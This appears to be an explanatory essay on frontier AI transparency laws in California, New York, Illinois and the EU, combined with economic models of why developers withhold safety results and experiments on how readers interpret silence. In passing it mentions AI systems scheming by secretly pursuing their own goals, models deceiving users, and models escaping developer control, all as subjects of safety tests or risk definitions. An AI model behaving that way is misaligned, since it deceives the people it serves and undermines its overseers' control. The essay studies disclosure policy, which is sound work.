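# Minimum disclosure rules and strategic silence in frontier AI transparency regimes

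## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and to whom

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to publish certain safety information or file it with a public authority. California adopted the first such law in the United States on 29 September 2025 and New York the second on 19 December, according to *The new frontier*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July 2026. The European Union addresses many of the same matters through its AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

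These laws address an imbalance of knowledge. A developer has its own test results, knows what went wrong during training, and has used the model in-house for weeks or months before anyone else sees it. Outsiders have only the finished product and whatever the developer chooses to publish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the California bill, quotes a group of experts who advised the governor and wrote that AI labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Disclosure laws narrow this gap, but a list of what a developer must disclose also shows what it may withhold, which gives a cautious company a natural place to stop disclosing.

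The required minimum is the least a developer can disclose and still comply with a rule. Strategic silence is when a developer withholds information it has, where the law allows it, because disclosure would hurt it more than silence. The harm might be bad press, a lost customer, an awkward question from a regulator or a hint to a competitor.

A hypothetical case shows how strategic silence differs from unlawful omission and permitted redaction. Suppose a large developer, before releasing a model, runs ten tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Nine are part of the procedure in the developer's published safety framework. The tenth is a researcher's side experiment, and its result is worrying. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework and their results. If the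 developer gives a false picture by omitting the worst of the nine results, it has probably broken the law, which also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it removes laboratory details because they would help a weapon-maker, the statute permits this, since it allows redactions for public safety and a few other reasons, including trade secrets. If it never mentions the tenth test because the result would hurt sales, it has probably done nothing unlawful, provided that what it did publish is not misleading without it. Only this last case is strategic silence. Outsiders often cannot tell the three cases apart, because the difference depends on what the developer knew and why it withheld information.

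### From pledges to law

Developers were publishing safety information before any state required it. They usually did so in a model card or system card, a document released with a model that describes its uses, limits and test results. Several companies also published frameworks explaining how they would assess and manage the most serious risks. In May 2024, twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, places these commitments among the lightest.

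Assembly staff observed that model cards varied widely in detail under the voluntary system, which could make some models look safer than others when they were not. A company that reports five alarming test results can look worse than one that reports none. In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature credits the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but adds that not all developers report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient".

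California's first attempt at a statute went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less.

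After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, set out the approach known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the approach into practice, explains that the state trusts developers, who hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the developers' claims. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy but rules written too late may leave the public exposed. The approach is appealing because disclosure produces evidence in the meantime.

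The working group cited the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a historical warning. The parallel supports a duty to disclose internal research. It also shows why the second half of the slogan matters, because a tobacco company could have filled in a form about its research practices without revealing the link to cancer. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends the disclosure-first approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

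### The four documents in California's law

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

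Nearly all of SB 53's disclosure requirements concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. SB 53 does not require a developer that learns its model gives poor medical advice to individual users to publish an assessment of the problem.

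The first document is the frontier AI framework, the developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A large developer must cover ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework every year and, when it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute sets the topics but, as Assembly staff noted, no particular standard for the disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they manage the risks. But a large developer must also comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty. It therefore writes part of its own legal minimum, and each specific promise it adds is another it could be penalized for breaking.

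Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic product facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A model card containing this information counts as the report, so companies can comply by using a type of document they were already producing.

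The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a model that stays inside the company does not require a transparency report, no matter how capable it is. But a large developer does send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It sends these summaries every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule, and the public does not see them.

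Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, which the statute defines narrowly, to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may file reports too. All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will receive an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, beginning in 2027.

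Two of the four documents are public and two are confidential. A developer can therefore disclose information to the state that it withholds from the public, so any judgment about whether it discloses "enough" has to specify the audience.

Under SB 53, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to make release disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice and to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, but the law offers no reward for doing either.

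### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's SB 53 but now closely resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and which IAPP calls an example of the "Sacramento Effect". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53 word for word. The differences are small, but most favor more disclosure. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it *handles* each topic in its framework, where California requires a description of how it *approaches* them. A developer that wants to file internal-use summaries less often than quarterly needs the agreement of the state office. Incidents must be reported within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, which makes it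 harder to delay reporting by prolonging an investigation. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them every two years. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois built on the same template. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in definitions, requirements and enforcement. It also reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". The Illinois law, SB 315, adds a requirement that large developers have an independent third party audit their safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American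 jurisdiction requires such audits, and LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, says they must be annual. The law and its duty to report incidents both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws that binds developers.

The EU's Code of Practice is based on the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Regulators can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

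| Regime | Who is covered | What is public | What goes to an authority | Deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency report at release | Internal-use summaries (quarterly by default) and incident reports, both confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
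| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Framework "in detail"; transparency report at release | Internal-use summaries (quarterly by default) and incident reports, both confidential, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; ownership statement | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Chiefly large frontier developers | Framework; transparency report before release | Internal-use summaries to the state emergency management agency; incident reports to that agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
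| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Framework, in redacted or summarised form if need be | Incident reports, to the European Commission's AI Office | Varies with severity |

The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois recipients and the 72-hour limit, and Carahsoft's summary gives the 24-hour rule.

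The federal government has no equivalent statute, but an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework through which companies can give it access to models before release. Six companies also signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates to 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

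### How SB 53 became narrower

California's required minimum could easily have been higher. SB 53 went through several versions in 2025, and the 11 September committee analysis lists what the latest amendments removed "to address opposition concerns".

The change with the largest effect on disclosure was to risk assessments for models that developers use internally. An earlier version would have made these assessments public, but the final version requires developers to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm, and exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies must provide the full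 set of documents.

Amendments weakened the "verify" side of "trust but verify" more than the "trust" side. According to CSIS, a duty to undergo independent audits from 2030 was added in July 2025 and removed before the final text, which only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. New York's bill also lost an audit duty. The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology must instead send recommendations to the legislature. The whistleblower protections no longer cover contractors, so an outside tester who finds something alarming has less protection than an employee. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

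A developer can still publish its internal-use assessments or hire an auditor, but the amendments left those decisions to the company instead of the legislature.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. One of their objections, if accepted, would have widened the law. They argued that risk depends on the model and not the size of the company, cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and pointed out that the *California Report* had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. This is a fair point, and SB 53 answers it only in part, since a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but has to publish only the basic product facts.

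The groups' other objections would have lowered the minimum. They wrote that quarterly filings on internal models would give criminals and foreign adversaries something to steal from a state office. That worry is strongest for detailed accounts of vulnerabilities and weaker for the summaries the law requires, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The groups also argued that developers should not have to disclose confidential information at all, rather than having to justify each redaction. Readers can see from a justified redaction that something is missing, but they could not see what an exemption had left out. On enforcement, the groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and sought at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident. The final law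 contains no correction period, but it lets developers amend an incident report as they learn more.

Supporters included labour unions, AI safety groups and one frontier developer, Anthropic, whose letter made two arguments that are in tension. The first was that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. If so, the law demanded little new disclosure from the companies that know the most, which fits CSIS's finding that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. The second was that without a law, competition would increasingly tempt labs to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. A legal minimum addresses that fear only in part, because a developer whose model card goes far beyond the minimum faces the same competitive pressure as before and could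 cut the card back a long way and still comply.

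## Why withheld information should come out, and why it often does not

Anthropic warned in its letter on SB 53 that competition would tempt labs to publish less about safety. A well-known argument in economics implies the opposite. If customers know that a company has unpublished test results, they should suspect that the results are bad, so any company whose results are better than customers suspect should publish them. Economists call this process unraveling, and in theory it ends with every company except the worst disclosing its results.

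*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a literature review by Dranove and Jin (2010), traces the word to a 1978 paper by Kip Viscusi, who used an example from the labour market. The two standard proofs date from 1981. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* proved the result for a seller and its buyers. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* proved it for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party such as a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator.

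### Five developers

Suppose five developers run the same safety test on their models and get scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers know that the scores run from 1 to 5 but not which developer has which, and they value a model at the score they expect it to have. A developer may publish its score or keep quiet, but it may not lie.

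At first, all five developers are silent. Customers cannot tell them apart, so they expect a score of 3 from each. The developer with a 5 gains two points by publishing and the developer with a 4 gains one, so both publish. Customers can now work out that the three silent developers have scores of 1, 2 and 3, so they lower their estimate to 2. The developer with a 3, which had nothing to gain before, now gains a point by publishing, so it publishes too. The estimate for the remaining two falls to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes. Only one developer is still silent, and customers can infer that its score is 1.

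A developer that can reason through these rounds in advance publishes at once. The argument works for any number of developers because, whenever the silent ones have different scores, at least one scores above their average and does better by publishing.

Vague statements do not help the developer either. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that might hold anything from zero to 100 apples. A careful buyer who reads "at least six" on a label will conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Likewise, a careful customer who reads that a model "scored at least 2" should assume that it scored 2. The argument about silence therefore also applies to the vague sentences that fill many safety documents. If a developer states that a model met the company's internal standard, a careful reader should assume that the model only just met it.

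The result holds even without competition. Grossman focused mainly on a single seller of a new product whose customers would never buy again, because he thought such a seller had the strongest reason to mislead. Even this seller discloses everything, since buyers will pay only for the worst quality consistent with what it has told them. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism". Lawyers and regulators usually call their conclusion, that whatever the seller withheld must be unfavourable, an adverse inference.

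If all this held in practice, there would be little need for transparency laws. Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure adds to a law against lying, and found that under his assumptions it adds nothing.

### What the argument assumes

Milgrom conditions his result on costless communication and on the decision-maker's ability to detect any withholding. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions, several of them strong. Four conditions cover most of what matters for AI developers.

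For withheld information to come out, disclosure has to be free and verifiable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because it is not specific enough. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. Readers also have to know that the information exists, or they will not notice that it is missing. They have to be sceptical enough to take a company's silence as a sign of bad news. Finally, everyone has to agree on which results are good and which are bad.

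The effect of dropping each condition is easier to measure with a continuous scale than with five scores. Let v, the quality of a developer's safety result, be uniform on [0,1], so that every value is equally likely and the average is 0.5. If the silent developers are all those with results below some cutoff x, their average result is x/2. When all four conditions hold, a developer at the cutoff gets x by publishing and x/2 by staying silent, so it publishes. This is true for every cutoff above zero, so the silent group shrinks to nothing.

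### When disclosure is costly

Now suppose that publishing costs a developer an amount c, on the same scale as v. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives a simplified version. A developer that publishes receives v − c. A silent developer receives the readers' estimate, x/2. The developer at the cutoff is the one for which the two are equal:

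x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

Developers with results below 2c, where c is the cost of publishing, stay silent. If c is 0.1, a developer whose result is 0.3 nets 0.2 by publishing, which beats the 0.1 that readers assign to silence. A developer at 0.15 would net only 0.05, so it stays silent and accepts an estimate of 0.1, even though its result is better. Readers know roughly who is in the silent group and estimate its average correctly, but they cannot tell a developer at 0.19 from one at 0.01.

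The cutoff rises twice as fast as the cost. At c = 0.25, half of all developers stay silent. At c = 0.5 or above, nobody publishes, because even a perfect result, minus the cost, is worth no more than the 0.5 that readers would assume anyway. Even developers with good results may therefore stay silent because of the cost.

For an AI developer, c includes the staff time needed to write up a result and have an outsider check it. Trade secrets probably matter more, because a detailed account of how a model resists misuse may show a rival how the developer trained it. Legal exposure also raises c, since a plaintiff's lawyer can quote a published test result. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what protects a developer that describes a risk before finding a fix, and suggested that without protection developers may have strong reasons to suppress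 such information.

Smith repeats a common criticism of the model, that the cost of disclosure should depend on what the company has to reveal. Legal exposure, for example, is greater for an alarming result than for a reassuring one, because the alarming result is more useful to a plaintiff. Suppose the cost is 0.2 for the worst possible result and falls steadily to zero for the best, so that it averages 0.1 across all developers. The condition at the cutoff becomes x − 0.2(1 − x) = x/2, which gives x = 0.29. The bottom 29 per cent of developers now stay silent, compared with 20 per cent under a flat cost of 0.1. A lawsuit risk that falls mainly on bad news therefore discourages disclosure more than a flat cost with the same average.

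A small reward for disclosure has the same effect as a large cost. The model assumes that a developer gains the full amount of any rise in readers' estimate of it. If it gains only a fraction w of that amount, the cutoff is 2c/w, so halving the reward doubles the share of developers who stay silent. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies report AI risks, suggests that w is low. Most companies acknowledge no AI risks in public, and those that do gain little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosing such risks is not yet normal.

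Developers might also want to agree among themselves not to publish. Readers' estimates are right on average whatever the developers do, so a developer that doesn't yet know its result expects an estimate of 0.5 with or without disclosure. With c = 0.1, it will publish 80 per cent of the time and lose an average of 0.08 for no expected gain. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. But any developer that then got a strong result would be tempted to break the commitment. The public also has an interest that the developer's calculation leaves out, because people outside the company can use a safety result to protect themselves.

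Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) reports Verrecchia's finding that more precise information lowers the cutoff, because withholding a precise result does the company more harm. Safety tests with noisy results should therefore produce more silence than tests with clear ones. Christina Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper, points out that the cost of revealing a secret can fall over time, which lowers the cutoff and may explain why companies report some figures late. A training method worth hiding when a model is released may be common knowledge a year later, but disclosing it then does little to help readers who had to decide at release whether to use the model.

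### When silence might be innocent

Costs cannot explain every case. Managers often keep forecasts private even when disclosing them would move their company's share price without helping any competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, attributed this reluctance to the fact that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

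Suppose again that disclosure is free, but that with probability q a developer has no result, perhaps because it never ran the test. It cannot prove this. A developer with a bad result can therefore keep quiet and hope readers assume it has none.

Let t be the cutoff below which developers with a result stay silent. Readers who meet a silent developer have two possibilities to weigh. With probability q it has no result, in which case its expected quality is the overall average of 1/2. With probability (1 − q)t it has a result below t, and such results average t/2. The readers' estimate is the weighted average of the two:

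[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

A developer exactly at the cutoff gets t by publishing, so the estimate for silence must also equal t. Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives

t² = q(1 − t)², so t = √q / (1 + √q).

At q = 0.5 the cutoff is 0.41, and at q = 0.1 it is 0.24. The share of all developers who are silent, whether or not they have a result, is exactly √q, so even a little doubt about whether developers have results allows a lot of silence. At q = 0.1, about 32% of developers are silent.

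| Chance that a developer has no result (q) | Developers with a result hide it below | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

When only one developer in a hundred has nothing to report, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten silent developers are hiding something. Readers know this and lower their estimate of a silent developer's result to 0.09. But because they can't tell which silent developers have nothing to report, developers with the worst results still do better by staying silent than by disclosing.

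In Dye's model, developers hide only below-average results, but in the cost model, a high enough c keeps almost all developers silent, including those with above-average results. Smith suggests using the cost model where a company clearly has the information, as when firms redact contracts that they must file with the US securities regulator. He thinks Dye's model suits cases like drug trials, where outsiders can't predict when results will arrive.

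Frontier developers fit both descriptions, depending on the test. Everyone assumes that a large developer has checked whether its new model will help build a biological weapon and so has some result. In that case q is close to zero, and only a disclosure cost can explain silence. But outsiders have no reason to think that anyone ran a researcher's side experiment, like the tenth test in the hypothetical case of the ten biological weapons tests. There q is close to one, and outsiders barely mark the developer down for saying nothing. The most novel findings, on dangers that nobody outside has thought to ask about, are therefore the easiest to withhold.

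Sometimes the doubt clears up afterwards. Jung and Kwon point out that when investors learn of bad news from another source, a manager may disclose information showing that things are less bad than they fear, which reveals that he had been withholding it. The AI equivalent would be a developer that responds to an outside researcher's alarming discovery with a milder internal test result dated three months earlier. The result might calm customers, but it would also show that the developer had known about the problem and kept quiet.

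A developer also has some control over q. If it never publishes a list of the tests it runs, readers can't tell whether it withheld a result or never ran the test. It can also decide not to run a test, and disclosure rules can affect that choice.

### Trusting readers and disputed rankings

The two models so far assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that a share n of readers are trusting and assume that a silent developer is average, while the rest reason as before. If disclosure is free and every developer has a result, the cutoff x below which developers stay silent satisfies x = n/2 + (1 − n)x/2, which gives x = n/(1 + n). The bottom fifth of developers therefore stay silent if a quarter of readers are trusting, and the bottom half do if all readers are. Dranove and Jin cite hospital patients as a possible example, since patients may go on believing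 that their own hospital is above average when it has published nothing. Experiments and market data are needed to tell how closely real audiences resemble these trusting readers.

The remaining condition, an agreed ranking, can fail even if disclosure is free and every reader is sceptical. In *Strategic Information Disclosure*, Hotz and Xiao (2006) studied products with several attributes, sold to customers with different preferences, and found cases in which a firm prefers to hide its quality whether it is high or low. In Dranove and Jin's explanation, better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which sets off a price war that hurts both good and bad firms.

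People often disagree about which safety results for AI models are better. A model that refuses nearly every question about computer viruses looks careful to a school but useless to a security company. Without an accepted standard, a reader who sees that a developer left out its refusal rate can't tell whether the rate was too low or too high, and so doesn't know which adverse inference to draw.

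Even a developer with the best result in the industry may prefer not to publish it. Dranove and Jin describe how cigarette makers, even those with less harmful products, were reluctant to discuss the long-term harm of smoking because doing so would have put people off cigarettes in general. An AI developer whose model deceives users less often than any rival's would face the same problem, since many customers would learn for the first time that such models deceive users at all. Dranove and Jin also mention sellers who keep quiet about a good result because they fear having to report a worse one later. A developer that publishes a new test for one model will have to explain why if the next system card omits it, which is a real deterrent when companies release several models a year.

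### Several audiences at once

Anyone can read a published test result. Suppose a developer finds that its new model is very good at discovering flaws in other people's software. Security companies will want to buy it. Rivals will learn that such a model is possible and may hurry to build their own. Regulators may ask for a delay. Years later, a court may treat the document as proof that the company knew of the danger, although if the company had stayed silent, the court might equally ask why it had warned nobody. A single cost c cannot capture these reactions, because they depend on what the result is.

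Smith describes a 1990 paper by Alfred Wagenhofer, who studied a firm that wants to impress investors while an opponent stands ready to harm it if the news is too good. Wagenhofer found outcomes in which firms disclose only moderate results. The uniform scale shows how this can happen. Let v now measure the model's skill at finding software flaws, and suppose customers pay more for a higher v. If readers come to believe that v is above 0.8, however, rivals and regulators react in ways that cost the developer 0.6. Even a developer with the best possible model nets only 0.4 by publishing. If every developer above 0.8 keeps quiet, readers can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness. The silent group consists of the developers below some cutoff s and those above 0.8, and its average is

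(s²/2 + 0.18) / (s + 0.2).

Setting this equal to s gives a cutoff of 0.43. Developers between 0.43 and 0.8 publish. Those above 0.8 stay silent, because they get 0.43 by doing so, which is more than they could net by publishing. The silent group therefore includes both the weakest models and the most dangerous ones.

Other outcomes are possible. If readers took all silence to mean a score of zero, every developer would do better by publishing, including those above 0.8. When developers face several audiences, how much they disclose can depend on what people already expect silence to mean, so two industries with identical costs might disclose very different amounts.

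*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies the multiple-audience problem to AI laboratories. It opens with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch the affected systems. By warning of the danger, Anthropic also revealed to competitors that it had built a model capable of finding the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records cannot show whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule.

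In Ding's model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous. It may also have reached a research milestone that its rival can't observe. A public warning prompts defenders to act, which reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. But dangerous findings are more common at advanced laboratories, so the rival can infer from the warning that the laboratory is more likely to have reached the milestone, and may speed up its own research in response. That hurts an advanced laboratory most, because it could lose its lead.

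Ding works through an example in which a warning is worth 4 to the laboratory that issues it, and an advanced laboratory loses 3 if a rival accelerates in response, while a less advanced one loses 1. The cost of preparing a report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. The rival accelerates after only 61 per cent of warnings because, if it always did so, too few advanced laboratories would issue warnings to make its extra effort worthwhile. An advanced laboratory therefore reports only when the cost of preparing the report is below 4 − 3 × 0.61, or about 2.2, while the limit for a less advanced one is about 3.4. As a result, among laboratories with evidence of danger, 18 per cent of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the less advanced ones.

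Rewarding laboratories for reporting more can make accidents more likely. When Ding raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7 through an outside reward, reporting rises to 33 and 50 per cent, but the rival now accelerates every time. The warnings reduce the overall probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at the lower value but increase it by 0.077 points at the higher one.

A confidential channel works better. Ding keeps the original value of 4 and adds the option of telling defenders without the rival finding out. Some advanced laboratories use this option, and the chance that the rival accelerates after each public warning falls from 61 per cent to 8 per cent. Both kinds of laboratory report more often, and the reduction in accident risk grows to 0.159 points. Ding chose these figures for illustration, so their sizes mean little. The result is still an argument for the confidential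 half of California's system, although SB 53's filings go to a state office instead of to the people who would patch the software. It also depends on the channel not leaking, and the business groups that opposed SB 53 doubted that the state's files would stay confidential.

In Ding's model, if a laboratory voluntarily warns others despite the cost and the rival's reaction, and its only reason is to prevent an accident that would also hurt the laboratory itself, then the warning must do more good than harm. This reasoning fails if the warning mainly protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

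### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In most of these examples, the developer wants its audience to think its model is safe, so it hides bad results. But a developer that wants a rival to slow down gains by making the danger look worse than it is, so it would rather hide reassuring results.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyzes this situation using two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting that a serious risk is approaching. Each lab must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. A lab that acts alone may lose its place in the race, so both wait for too high a level of risk before acting. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed, and here the labs keep racing even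 after compelling warnings.

Sharing evidence ought to help labs out of the trap, but sharing it selectively can make matters worse. Suppose a lab runs ten tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, and three give alarming results. If the lab shows its rival only those three, the rival has to wonder what any other tests found. If it suspects exaggeration, it will discount the alarming results, even accurate ones. Unraveling would solve the problem if the rival knew there had been ten tests, because it could treat the seven missing results as reassuring and judge the danger correctly. In practice, the rival rarely knows how many tests the lab has run, and unraveling fails in Dye's model because the same kind of knowledge is missing.

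The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. But the rival most able to check a warning about a new capability is one that has nearly built the same capability, and by then there is less time to act. A lab much further behind would have more time, but it would have to take the warning on trust.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

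Outsiders can verify only some of a developer's claims. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test whether it refuses dangerous requests, so a false claim about its refusals is risky. The public cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, or check what happened during training. For claims about these, readers depend on the law against misleading statements, which has an exception for good faith, and on any outside evaluators the developer has let in. Grossman's assumption that nobody lies is a reasonable approximation for specific test scores but a poor one for general assurances.

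Disclosure has costs. Developers guard their training methods closely and face lawsuits and regulators on several fronts, and some details of a biological or cyber test would help an attacker. Readers also have only a rough idea of which tests a developer has run. Together, these two problems keep more developers silent than either does alone. On the uniform scale, developers with results below 0.2 stay silent if disclosure has a cost of 0.1, and those with results below 0.24 stay silent if there is a one-in-ten chance that a developer has no result. With both, the cutoff rises to 0.35.

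People agree on how to rank only a few results from good to bad, such as whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. For the rest, the same capability that attracts customers may alarm a regulator.

This suggests that companies will keep a good deal of information to themselves unless a rule requires them to disclose it. But the same models predict less candour than real companies show. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news voluntarily, and he cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that voluntary disclosure models could not account for how often they do so. He attributes part of the gap to the assumption that managers care only about today's share price. A manager may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit for withholding the news. Both motives apply to a frontier developer, which deals with the same regulators,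 evaluators and large customers at every release. Publishing an embarrassing result now can make them more likely to believe the developer when it later has good news to report.

Whether that investment is worthwhile depends on the readers. A sceptical customer would have to notice that one developer's system card omits a test that another's reports, know enough about the test to see why it matters, and be willing to switch models because of the omission. Unraveling requires enough customers, or a regulator acting for them, to do all of this.

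## How real audiences respond to silence

Withheld information comes out only if readers treat silence as bad news. Economists have tested whether people do this in laboratory games that students play for money and in markets where some sellers disclose and others don't. They found that most people are somewhat suspicious of silence, but not enough to force full disclosure.

### A guessing game

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports the standard experiment, which resembles the example of the five developers. One player, the sender, privately sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or sends nothing. The other player, the receiver, guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 when the sender sends nothing, and senders would then reveal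 every number above 1.

Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. When Jin and colleagues asked the players what they expected, the senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were right on average, so those who hid low numbers had mostly judged their audience correctly.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, repeated the game with 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half played a close copy of the original, and half played a version with two secret numbers. Everyone played 50 rounds in a fixed role, with a new random partner each round and no feedback until the end.

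| | One-number game | Two-number game |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s revealed | 6% | 16% |
| Share of 2s revealed | 29% | 51% |
| Share of 3s revealed | 73% | 77% |
| Share of 4s revealed | 92% | 91% |
| Share of 5s revealed | 95% | 93% |
| Average of the numbers kept back | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Average guess for a number kept back | 2.25 | 2.58 |

In the one-number game, receivers' average guess after silence was 2.25, when the right answer was 1.79. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. The receivers' error is as large as if 38 per cent of them had guessed 3 and the rest had been right on average.

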